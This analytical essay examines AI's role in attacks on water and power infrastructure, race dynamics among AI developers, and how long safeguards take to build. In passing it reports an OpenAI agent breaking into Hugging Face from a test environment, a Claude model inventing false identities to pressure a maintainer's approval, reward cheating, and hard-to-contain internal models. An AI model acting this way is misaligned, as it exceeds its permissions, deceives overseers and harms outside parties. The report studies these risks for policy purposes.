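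An intruder who understands a controller may still not understand the plant, because no manual explains what happens in a particular town when a pump stops. An intruder who reaches the controller can sometimes find out by copying its project file, which contains the program for that site. FBI, CISA, NSA and others' *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a case in which hackers left the ordinary functions of such a program running but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits, which takes real knowledge of the process. AI reads software well, and a project file is software, so working out how a plant runs will probably get easier. In February, Bengio and colleagues still found that leading models had trouble reasoning about physical space, but models have improved a great deal since.

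Crude disruption requires much less knowledge. In the attacks on US water utilities that began on 27 July, hackers changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, so operators could no longer monitor or control their equipment. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) lists loss of pressure and flooding among the effects. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. Destroying a pump or a transformer is harder because the attacker has to push it beyond its limits until it breaks, while its protective devices fail to react.

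AI's known contribution to the damaging step is the set of scripts that US agencies warned about in August. The targeted sectors include manufacturing, energy, water and chemical processing (NSA, 2026). The scripts could read and change a controller's memory and program, but the hackers seem to have used them mostly for reconnaissance and testing, according to Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*.

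Physical slack in the system and people who can work without computers are the best protection against AI-enabled disruption. ASIS's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* describes two towns in Minnesota, where hackers targeted at least 30 municipal water facilities. In Braham, staff noticed a faulty well, isolated the affected system, restored a backup and had the plant running again in 90 minutes. Residents never lost water, because the town's tower usually holds enough for two days. Plymouth found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations, disconnected them and ran everything manually until it resolved the breach. *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, notes that officials across the affected states reported no evidence of unsafe drinking water.

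This protection has limits. In the campaign that US agencies attribute to Iranian-affiliated hackers, some of the hackers' changes disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could become unsafe without the operators knowing. Manual operation also requires staff. A town can send its crew to 16 sites for a few days, but it can't borrow crews from neighbouring towns if hackers have hit them too. The FBI and EPA pointed out that outside contractors often set up similar networks for several customers, so a method that works at one utility may work at others. AI can speed up the work of repeating a known method at many sites.

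### Which attacks involved AI

| Attack | Physical effect | Known role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian grid, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours | None |
| Volt Typhoon, disclosed 2023–24 | None | None |
| Monterrey water utility, January 2026 | None; the attempt to reach the control network failed | Did most of the technical work |
| Iranian-affiliated attacks on US controllers, since March 2026 | Disruption and financial loss at some organisations | None |
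| US water utilities, since 27 July 2026 | Pressure loss, flooding, boil-water notices | None confirmed |
| British generator, July 2026 | Four-day shutdown | None |
| Scripts against Siemens controllers, August 2026 | None reported | Wrote the scripts |

AI is confirmed to have contributed to two of the attacks, but not to any that had a physical effect. Dragos reports that it has not seen attackers use AI to compromise and disrupt infrastructure autonomously.

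The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Investigators often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote a script, and attackers have had capable models for only a short time. The British case is also poorly documented. The government told The Irish Times (2026) that the incident affected a small-scale generator, but SecurityWeek observed that most coverage relied on one newspaper's account and included almost nothing from official sources.

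The August warning about AI-written scripts came during the water attacks, but it is unclear whether the two are connected. Axios reported that the scripts targeted a device with a key role in those attacks. However, the scripts were for Siemens controllers, and by 30 July the FBI had seen the new wave of water attacks only on two series of Rockwell controllers. A connection is still possible because the Iranian-affiliated hackers had targeted Siemens controllers earlier in the year. Responsibility for the July wave is also uncertain. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* reports that officials suspect hackers backed by Iran, but the FBI and EPA named nobody in their announcement.

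### Multiplying the steps

An attack causes serious harm only if every step succeeds, so its overall probability is a product:

P(serious harm) = P(entry) × P(crossing) × P(knowledge) × P(action) × P(failed recovery)

Each factor is the probability that a step succeeds if the earlier ones did. The figures below are invented and apply to one determined attempt against one utility.

| Case | Entry | Crossing to OT | Knowledge | Action | Failed recovery | Total |
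|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 in 2,000 |
| AI makes entry certain | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| AI helps with four steps | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.1 | about 1 in 220 |
| Controller on the internet, no AI | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 in 200 |

The most a hacking tool could do at the entry step is make success certain, and that only doubles the total because entry was already the easy part. In the next case, no step becomes more than twice as likely to succeed, but the total rises ninefold. A model that is moderately useful at every step may therefore matter more than one that is excellent at finding browser flaws.

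The last row shows how much the risk depends on the utility. Leaving a controller on the open internet raises the risk about as much as AI assistance with four steps. If good manual fallback reduced the chance of failed recovery from 0.1 to 0.02, the total risk with AI assistance would fall from about 1 in 220 to 1 in 1,100.

AI can also raise the number of attempts. If n attempts are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

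1 − (1 − P)^n

At the original success rate, 100 attempts have about a 5% chance of producing at least one success. AI assistance at four steps raises that chance to 36%, while making 1,000 attempts at the original rate raises it to 39%. Cheaper attacks could therefore be as dangerous as more skilful ones, because they allow more attempts, and many people might carry them out. According to Newsday, authorities in Sweden, Poland, Denmark and Norway have warned of Russia-linked hackers targeting infrastructure, including power plants and dams.

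Real attempts are not independent. When many utilities share a contractor's network design, an attack method may succeed or fail at all of them. The average number of utility failures stays the same, but they are more likely to happen at the same time, which exhausts repair crews. The calculation also leaves out severity. Most successful attacks on a single small utility would disrupt one town for about a week, while a regional blackout would require success at many sites or at a few unusually important ones.

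### Agents that exceed their permissions

OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, which shows that an agent can get into an outside organisation's systems without anyone choosing that organisation as a target. Nothing about the incident suggests that the agent intended to do damage. This is somewhat reassuring for utilities, because an agent without that intent has little reason to learn how a plant works and then push it beyond its safe limits.

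An agent that a utility has installed itself starts inside the network, perhaps with access to the control systems, and the utility may have given it the manuals and fault reports. It therefore doesn't need to take most of the steps that slow down a hacker. The remaining danger is that it takes a harmful action by mistake, such as restarting a controller to clear an alarm while the pump is needed. Such a mistake is unlikely on any given day, but an agent may make thousands of decisions a month.

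Human approval is the usual remedy, but a model may try to pressure the person who gives it. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 invented false identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving something. A tired control-room operator could face similar pressure. Astra's results in OpenAI's follow-up tests suggest that newer models may be less inclined to do this.

Few utilities seem to be exposed to this risk so far. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 32 people at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations, conducted between December 2025 and April 2026. Staff at all but one of the organisations used public AI tools without approval, and one participant estimated that 80% or 90% of people did. But the staff asked questions and read the answers themselves. The researchers found no unapproved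 use of agents, no unapproved use in safety-critical work and no major incidents. However, the interviewees were mostly senior managers, who may not know everything their staff do, and some organisations reported that the users included administrators with high-level access.

### Dependence on AI that works as intended

Pendleton and colleagues are more concerned about AI that utilities adopt officially. They argue that AI is becoming essential to managing the electricity grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet for good reasons and acquired security problems that they still struggle with.

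This sounds more advanced than the adoption reported in the Australian interviews, where official use of frontier AI was cautious and tightly controlled. The two accounts cover different countries, and "AI" in the American one probably includes narrower programs that utilities have used for years, such as those that forecast demand. For frontier models, the warning about dependence is best read as a forecast. Dependence may develop gradually, since a utility can come to rely on a tool without deciding to.

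Dependence is more dangerous when many utilities rely on the same few suppliers. Suppose that 20 utilities each have a 1% chance per year of a serious AI failure. If their systems are separate, they can expect one failure among them every five years, and neighbours can help. If all 20 use one model and only a fault in that model can cause the failure, each utility still fails as often on average, but all 20 fail together about once a century. Thapa and colleagues point out that the shared component could instead be a data source, a cloud provider or an update channel used by otherwise unrelated organisations. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky raised a similar concern about cloud computing in 2024, and they regard several large cloud outages since then as confirmation.

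AI also depends on the services it helps to run. Data centres use electricity and water, and telecommunications networks carry their results. A blackout might therefore cut off a remote model that a grid operator was relying on to restore power.

People were the last line of defence in both Ukraine and Minnesota. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to gradually replace human labour, which would leave fewer chances to step in or reverse a decision. Staff who remain may lose practice or get used to accepting what the system recommends, which researchers call automation bias. Thapa and colleagues add that some automated decisions may happen too fast for anyone to intervene. Weaker human backup would also make ordinary attacks worse. If the chance of failed recovery in the earlier table rose from 0.1 to 0.3, the risk at the starting point would triple even if attackers became no more capable.

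### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Experts disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Those interviewed for *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) see large gains for both, because AI makes specialised industrial systems easier to target but also gives security teams capabilities they never had before.

Defenders can look for flaws before attackers do. A company that makes controllers can run a capable model on its own code before it sells the product, with all the documentation available and no need to hide. Attackers can't exploit a flaw that the company removes at that stage. Utilities can likewise search their own networks for forgotten modems and weak passwords. Defenders also benefit because a physical attack takes several steps. An attacker needs to succeed only once to get into a network, but must succeed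 at every step to cause a physical failure, so defenders can prevent the failure by stopping any one step.

The case for the attackers depends on what happens after someone finds a flaw in equipment already in use. When a supplier publishes an update, attackers can study it to work out what was wrong. AI speeds this up, and models like Astra are already very good at exploiting known flaws. The period of exposure is roughly

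installation time − time to develop an exploit

or zero if the update comes first. Suppose an office installs updates after seven days and a plant after 180. If attackers need 30 days to develop an exploit, the office is never exposed and the plant is exposed for 150 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the office is exposed for six days and the plant for 179.

The plant loses more additional days, but it was already exposed for most of the period. Faster exploits therefore change less for operational technology than people often assume, because slow updates already gave attackers plenty of time. The number of flaws may matter more. If AI finds ten times as many and suppliers publish the fixes, each plant has more known openings while it waits for its next planned outage. A plant can install many updates during one outage, but the FBI and EPA note that controllers at the end of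 their commercial life no longer receive any.

Neither side of this argument applies much to the water attacks of 2026, because finding unknown flaws before attackers did would have done little to protect the affected towns. The agencies traced the attacks to controllers that anyone could reach over the internet, and told utilities to disconnect the devices and set strong passwords.

The balance between attackers and defenders therefore probably differs between organisations. A software company with a large security team can use AI to find flaws and fix them within days, so it may well end up safer. A small water utility may have the same tools but nobody to use them. ASIS quotes Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, as saying, "The threat is geopolitical, while the defense is municipal." For such utilities, AI probably favours the attackers at present, and better models won't change that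 unless someone also pays for the staff and equipment to act on what the models find.

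## Whether competition makes developers and governments less careful

The danger to a small water utility also depends on how carefully developers test and release their AI models. Premise 2 is that competition makes them less careful. Two mathematical models show how that could happen, but their results depend on what the winner gets and who bears the losses from accidents. The conduct of AI companies and governments in 2026 is a more direct test of the premise, though the motives for their decisions are often unclear.

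### A race with one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is large, capability affects who wins more than skipping precautions does.

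A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

In one example, two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows any team's capability, even its own. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, a team that cuts its safety by one percentage point becomes about one point more likely to win. Winning is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.008. It also loses 0.005, because the risk of disaster rises by one point in the half of cases where it wins. The gain is larger, so both teams cut safety. The gain and the loss become equal at a safety level of 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team's expected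 payoff is then 0.25, half of what it would get if both took full precautions.

The general solution in this case is s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With five teams, the same cut in safety still adds about one percentage point to a team's chance of winning. But each team now wins only a fifth of the time, so it loses less on average from the extra risk. Safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

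Knowing more about rivals can also raise the risk. If everyone knows every team's capability, the most capable team wins, but its lead limits how many precautions it can take. Its safety level is the lead divided by e, again up to 1, because if it took more precautions, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to overtake it by taking risks. With two teams, the average lead is one third, so the chance of disaster is two thirds. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks to compensate.

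The table applies the formulas from the paper, with µ and e equal to 1 unless the row states otherwise.

| Chance of disaster | No capabilities known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Adding teams can reduce the chance of disaster if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. A larger field makes it more likely that the winner is a strong team that had no need to take risks. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

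Today's AI companies know a lot about each other because outsiders test new models soon after release. The three leading models on Epoch's public index were only four points apart. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a small, well-known lead is dangerous. But that isn't a good reason for regulators to hide test results, because companies can hardly agree to slow down together if they can't check on each other. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can interfere with trust.

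### When rules help and when they hinder

The race for a single prize leaves out the money AI companies earn from each model along the way. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes this income in a race that lasts W rounds. The teams share an income b in each round, and the first to finish wins a prize B. A careful team pays a cost c per round and moves at speed 1. A careless team pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, v. With probability r, it suffers a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. In each round, someone may also detect its carelessness, in which case it loses that round's income.

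Han and colleagues compare the behaviour that spreads in a simulated population of 100 teams with the behaviour that would be best for the teams as a group. Each team can always be careful, always be careless, or start carefully and then copy what its rival did in the previous round. Teams tend to imitate those that earn more.

In a short race the prize matters far more than the income. In one example, the prize is 10,000 and the race lasts 100 rounds, so the prize is worth 100 per round, compared with an income of 4. Two careless teams finish v times as fast as two careful ones but keep their gains only with probability 1 − r. Being careful is therefore better for both if

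r > 1 − 1/v

But a careless team that races against a careful one wins the whole prize instead of half. That makes carelessness more tempting, and careful behaviour spreads only if

r > 1 − 1/(3v)

If careless teams are 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, the two thresholds are setback risks of about 33% and 78%. Above 78%, teams are careful without being forced. Between 33% and 78%, all teams would be better off being careful, but carelessness spreads, so regulation helps. Below 33%, teams gain more from speed than they lose from setbacks, so a rule that slowed them down would suppress useful innovation. With more than two teams, the range in which regulation helps gets wider, and the range in which teams are careful without it disappears.

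In a long race, teams can instead be too careful. If the race lasts a million rounds, the same prize is worth only 0.01 per round, much less than the regular income. Careful teams and copiers then do well, even at some levels of risk where carelessness would be better for the group. In the paper's example, precautions cost 1, so two careful teams earn 4/2 − 1 = 1 each per round. Two careless teams that nobody monitors earn 2(1 − r) each, which is more as long as the risk, r, is below 50%. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in such cases.

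This conclusion needs a correction before it is applied to infrastructure, because the paper measures welfare by the teams' average payoff. In one version of the model, a setback also hurts the other teams, but the customers of a water utility are not in the race. If the risk of a setback is 20% in a short race and careless teams are 1.5 times as fast, carelessness earns 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as much as care. If each setback also caused a public loss equal to a careful team's earnings, the expected public loss would be 0.2 times those earnings, which cancels the gain. With any larger public loss, requiring care would be better for society, even though the teams would earn less.

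It is unclear which kind of race AI companies are in. They already earn a great deal from their current models, as in a long race. But a company whose leaders expect superintelligence within a year or two will probably behave as if the race is short, whether or not they are right.

Both models also treat the race as more decisive than it probably is. A company that finishes second in AI can still have a very profitable business, and a customer such as a utility may prefer the more reliable product to the one that came out first. Neither model includes public anger after an accident or a court that makes a developer pay for a blackout. The chance of detection in Han and colleagues' model is a crude substitute for liability. When they extended the penalty to later rounds, their results for short races did not change, because the prize was still much larger than the lost income. Liability would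 have to threaten the prize itself to have much effect in short races.

### Promises and rules that weakened

Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is the best-documented case of competition weakening a commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version removed this commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive making the same argument, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

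Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. First, if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. Second, if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. It makes no such promise for a close race against a less careful rival, the situation in which Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the least care.

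In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons besides competition: its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. Anthropic also acknowledges in the policy that no careful developer has yet paused and been overtaken in the way it fears. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Competition clearly weakened a promise here, but these documents contain no sign that Anthropic skipped a test because of a rival.

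In 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing of its models from months to days. Automated tests are faster than manual ones, so less time does not always mean less care, but a cut of that size would be hard to explain by automation alone.

Governments are under similar pressure. On 21 May 2026, President Trump postponed the signing of an executive order on AI and cybersecurity a few hours before the ceremony. According to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026), the order would have created a voluntary framework for companies to share new models with the government before release. PBS News' *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order* (2026) reports that Trump told reporters the United States was ahead of China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". Nextgov's *White House postpones signing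 of AI executive order* (2026) reports a more mundane explanation from some sources, that several technology executives could not attend.

Both explanations may be true, but Trump's own statement is strong evidence that competition mattered. It is evidence of only a modest effect, though, because the framework was voluntary and Trump signed an order in June.

The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assesses whether the company's models could cause catastrophes, is weaker evidence. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this and named research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, who all report to its head of safety. Engadget corrected its story in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), saying the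 only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

Even if the original report was right, it would be hard to tell whether the company became less careful. Specialists who work beside the engineers may notice problems sooner than a separate team would, but this arrangement may leave nobody responsible for the overall risk. The reported motive was to streamline the company before it sold shares to the public, which is a commercial pressure but different from the fear that a rival will launch first.

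Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of research there and at OpenAI, said the two companies were more focused on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety (PBS News' *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). A researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) said companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

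More than two dozen sources spoke to Mills in November for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026). They said many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that it might slow down even at a cost, and that it had delayed the start of a recent model's training to improve security.

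These accounts come from people with inside knowledge, but alarmed employees are more likely to talk to reporters than satisfied ones. The November report also partly counts against premise 2, since a company that holds back its strongest model is giving up revenue for the sake of safety. But a model that is held back can still do harm, as an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, started inside a test environment.

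### OpenAI's pause

The strongest evidence against premise 2 is OpenAI's response to that break-in. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it improved its isolation and monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. If staff could not rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes, they were expected to pause the activity.

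OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its own framework had committed it to pausing once a model reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it paused when Astra appeared to reach that level. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August. The company also voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay Astra's release, as a White House official confirmed in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

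OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic, did not slow down at the same time. Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). OpenAI's decision to stop while its rival continued suggests that it did not care only about winning.

But the pause came after OpenAI's models had attacked another company, when politicians and the press were watching closely. It also did fairly little harm to OpenAI's competitive position. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after its first warning about the model, and Astra still scored higher than Anthropic's best model on Epoch's public index. OpenAI's conduct is good evidence that a company will accept a delay of several weeks after a frightening incident, but nobody yet knows whether it would accept a delay of a year that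 put a rival ahead.

The race models leave out learning from smaller accidents. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the only accident is the final disaster. Real developers get warnings along the way, which can make them more careful. A warning may come from a failed experiment, but it may also come from an accident that harms the public, such as a town losing its water, which is a problem for legislators.

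### Limits that rivals would share

Several leaders of AI companies now say they can't safely slow down alone and want governments or rivals to impose restraint on everyone (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits with perplexity as the shared measure (Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026)). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower perplexity usually means a more capable model. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

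A week later, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before each increase in capability. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

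A company could stay within a limit based on perplexity while its models became more dangerous, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Mills says reinforcement learning has contributed both to recent gains in capability and to models' tendency to cheat for rewards. A badly chosen limit might therefore encourage companies to rely on reinforcement learning, the riskier way of making progress.

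Mills also mentions an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about pacing frontier development. That would fit Anthropic's explanation of its February decision, since a developer may refuse to limit itself alone and still accept a limit that binds its rivals. Armstrong and colleagues likewise suggest agreements as a way for teams to escape the race to the bottom. So far, though, there is no binding agreement, and it is easy to offer restraint on the condition that others accept it too.

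The record therefore supports a narrower version of premise 2. Competition makes companies and governments reluctant to commit in advance, and there is some evidence that it shortens testing. It has not stopped companies from slowing down when they saw a danger in their own models. A legislator should not rely on a voluntary promise to pause in a close race, but does not have to assume that developers ignore danger.

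### Rivals that sabotage each other

States might also restrain each other by threats. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call their version "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, because a state that loses control of its AI endangers everyone, and a state that keeps control of a sufficiently powerful AI could dominate the others. Each government knows its rivals would do this, so it has less reason to try.

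The sabotage could range from hidden cyberattacks that spoil a training run to physical strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues believe this threat already exists because AI projects are fairly easy to disrupt. To keep it stable, they recommend that states communicate clearly how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and make them more transparent to rivals.

This scheme deliberately makes data centres targets, and its list of possible steps includes open cyberattacks on their cooling systems and nearby power plants before any physical strike. Building a data centre far from a city protects residents from a missile, but they could still lose power if the data centre shares a power station or transmission line with homes and hospitals. On-site generators that supply only the data centre would reduce this problem. A state that already has hidden access to a rival's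 utilities, as Volt Typhoon did in the United States, could use it for such an attack. If deterrence failed, even a well-run utility might face an attack because of a customer's AI project.

Deterring states from building dangerous AI by threatening to attack their projects might not work. Progress in AI is much harder to detect than a nuclear attack. Even METR, with staff inside Anthropic, could not measure the acceleration there precisely. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less, so it might attack a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. States would also have a reason to hide or scatter their projects, which would make progress even harder to detect.

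Sabotage may also only delay a rival's AI project. A government can rebuild a data centre, and its researchers would still have their knowledge and perhaps copies of the model. Rivals would have to keep attacking to prevent superintelligence this way. A strike on the territory of a nuclear power could start a war, so the threat may not be credible, and carrying it out might do more harm than the project it was meant to stop. Greater transparency would reduce the risk of mistakes, but it requires states to show their rivals the sites those rivals are threatening to attack. States that trusted each other enough to do that could probably agree on limits directly.

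### Safeguards that would make sense without a race

Utilities would still face attacks if a single careful developer built every frontier model and no government worried about falling behind. Hackers have caused a blackout in Ukraine and disrupted American water supplies without any confirmed help from AI. In May 2021, criminals infected Colonial Pipeline's office computers with ransomware, which led the company to shut down a major fuel pipeline to the US East Coast for several days.

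Most operator protections would therefore still be justified. In the earlier illustration, an attempt on a controller connected to the internet was ten times as likely to cause serious harm as an attempt on one behind an office network, with no AI in either case. Utilities should take controllers off the internet, replace default passwords, keep backups and practise manual operation however AI companies behave. Limits on a utility's own AI would also remain useful, since a tool can recommend an unsafe switching action even if its developer spent years testing it.

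The race matters more for the timing of expensive work. Without a race, a utility might reasonably keep an old controller until the end of its working life. If competition speeds up AI development and shortens the warning time, the utility has more reason to replace its most exposed controllers early.

Model limits would lose more of their justification, though not all of it. Testing before release would still be worthwhile because even a careful developer can overlook a dangerous ability. Staged access would still give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers could use the same model, and the developer would lose less by delaying because no rival could take advantage of it. But a careful developer would probably do both voluntarily, which weakens the case for requiring them by law. An imposed halt would have hardly any purpose because the developer would stop by itself.

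## Whether safeguards can be built after a warning

A utility has no need to protect its plant years in advance if it will have time to do so once the danger is clear. Premise 3 is that it won't have time. Waiting is too late when

decision time + building time > warning time

The left side is the lead time. For a law, the decision includes the debate, the drafting of detailed rules and any lawsuits. For a utility, it includes finding the money and choosing a contractor. Building time ends only when the protection works on site.

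Faster AI progress matters here only because it shortens the warning. It does not make a contractor slower at rewiring a pumping station.

### How long protection has taken

| Measure | Start | In force or delivered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding US grid standards | Blackout, August 2003 | June 2007 | 3 years 10 months |
| US incident-reporting rule | Law passed, March 2022 | Still pending in November 2026 | Over 4½ years |
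| EPA cybersecurity requirement for water | Memorandum, March 2023 | Withdrawn in October 2023 | Never |
| Large power transformer | Order | Delivery | About 1½ to 4 years |
| Reporting duty for pipelines | Colonial Pipeline attack, 7 May 2021 | 28 May 2021 | 3 weeks |
| Order to disconnect SolarWinds software | 13 December 2020 | 14 December 2020 | 1 day |

The blackout of August 2003 cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Reliability standards for the American grid were voluntary at the time, although expert panels had recommended binding ones even earlier, after two large blackouts in the western states in 1996. Congress authorised binding standards two years after the 2003 blackout. The federal energy regulator, FERC, then had to certify an organisation to write them and approve the first set. FERC approved the first binding cybersecurity standards only in January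 2008 and gave utilities more time to comply.

The incident-reporting law would make infrastructure operators report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the law to concerns raised by attacks such as the one on Colonial Pipeline. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024 and missed the legal deadline of October 2025, and a government shutdown disrupted its schedule. The rule reached the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Many commenters on the proposal wanted a narrower scope and a lighter burden. The EU has also postponed fixed dates for duties under its AI Act. The delay to the CISA rule affects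 warnings as well as safeguards, because a report from one utility can warn others.

Three weeks after the Colonial attack, pipeline operators had to start reporting incidents. The duty was similar, but the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security, could already issue directives without the usual public consultation. In July 2021 it also ordered specific protections, including separating office networks from control networks. Acting this quickly led to problems, as operators complained that the detailed requirements did not suit industrial equipment, and TSA rewrote them a year later.

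CISA's emergency directives are faster still. After hackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software, CISA told federal civilian agencies to disconnect the affected products by noon the next day. It cannot give such an order to a town's water utility. (Governments can also act very fast on AI models, as the export controls of June 2026 showed.)

The EPA tried to introduce cybersecurity safeguards for water systems quickly, without clear authority to do so. In March 2023 it told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems, arguing that existing rules already required this. Three states sued, two associations of water utilities joined them, and a federal court suspended the requirement in July. The EPA withdrew it in October. States inspect most community water systems every three years, so if the requirement had stayed in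 force, inspectors would probably have asked most of them about exposed controllers before the attacks of July 2026. Nobody knows how many utilities would have acted on any problems found.

Emergency powers cannot eliminate equipment delays. In 2024 a council that advises the US president on infrastructure reported waits of 80 to 210 weeks for large transformers. Controllers are easier to buy, but plants usually keep them for 10 to 15 years or more. A utility that replaces its controllers evenly over 15 years will have replaced only about 13% two years after a warning. It can replace the most exposed ones sooner, but it still has to test each replacement and schedule an outage.

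### How soon attackers use a new flaw

The most common warning in cybersecurity is the publication of a software flaw, and it now often comes too late. Google's security analysts found that the average time from the release of a fix to the first known attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The estimate for 2025 is minus seven days, which Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) interprets to mean that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a fix exists.

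Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that a plant installs updates after 180 days. It would be exposed for 117 days with the 2018 average and 187 days with the 2025 average. For an office that installs them after seven days, exposure would rise from zero to 14 days.

An average can be negative even if most flaws come with some warning, since attackers may use a few of them for months before anyone notices. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) uses the day a flaw enters the public catalogue as a proxy for when defenders learn of it. Among flaws known to have been exploited, the share exploited on or before that day has stayed between about 23% and 29% since 2024, so defenders got no warning from the catalogue for roughly a quarter of them.

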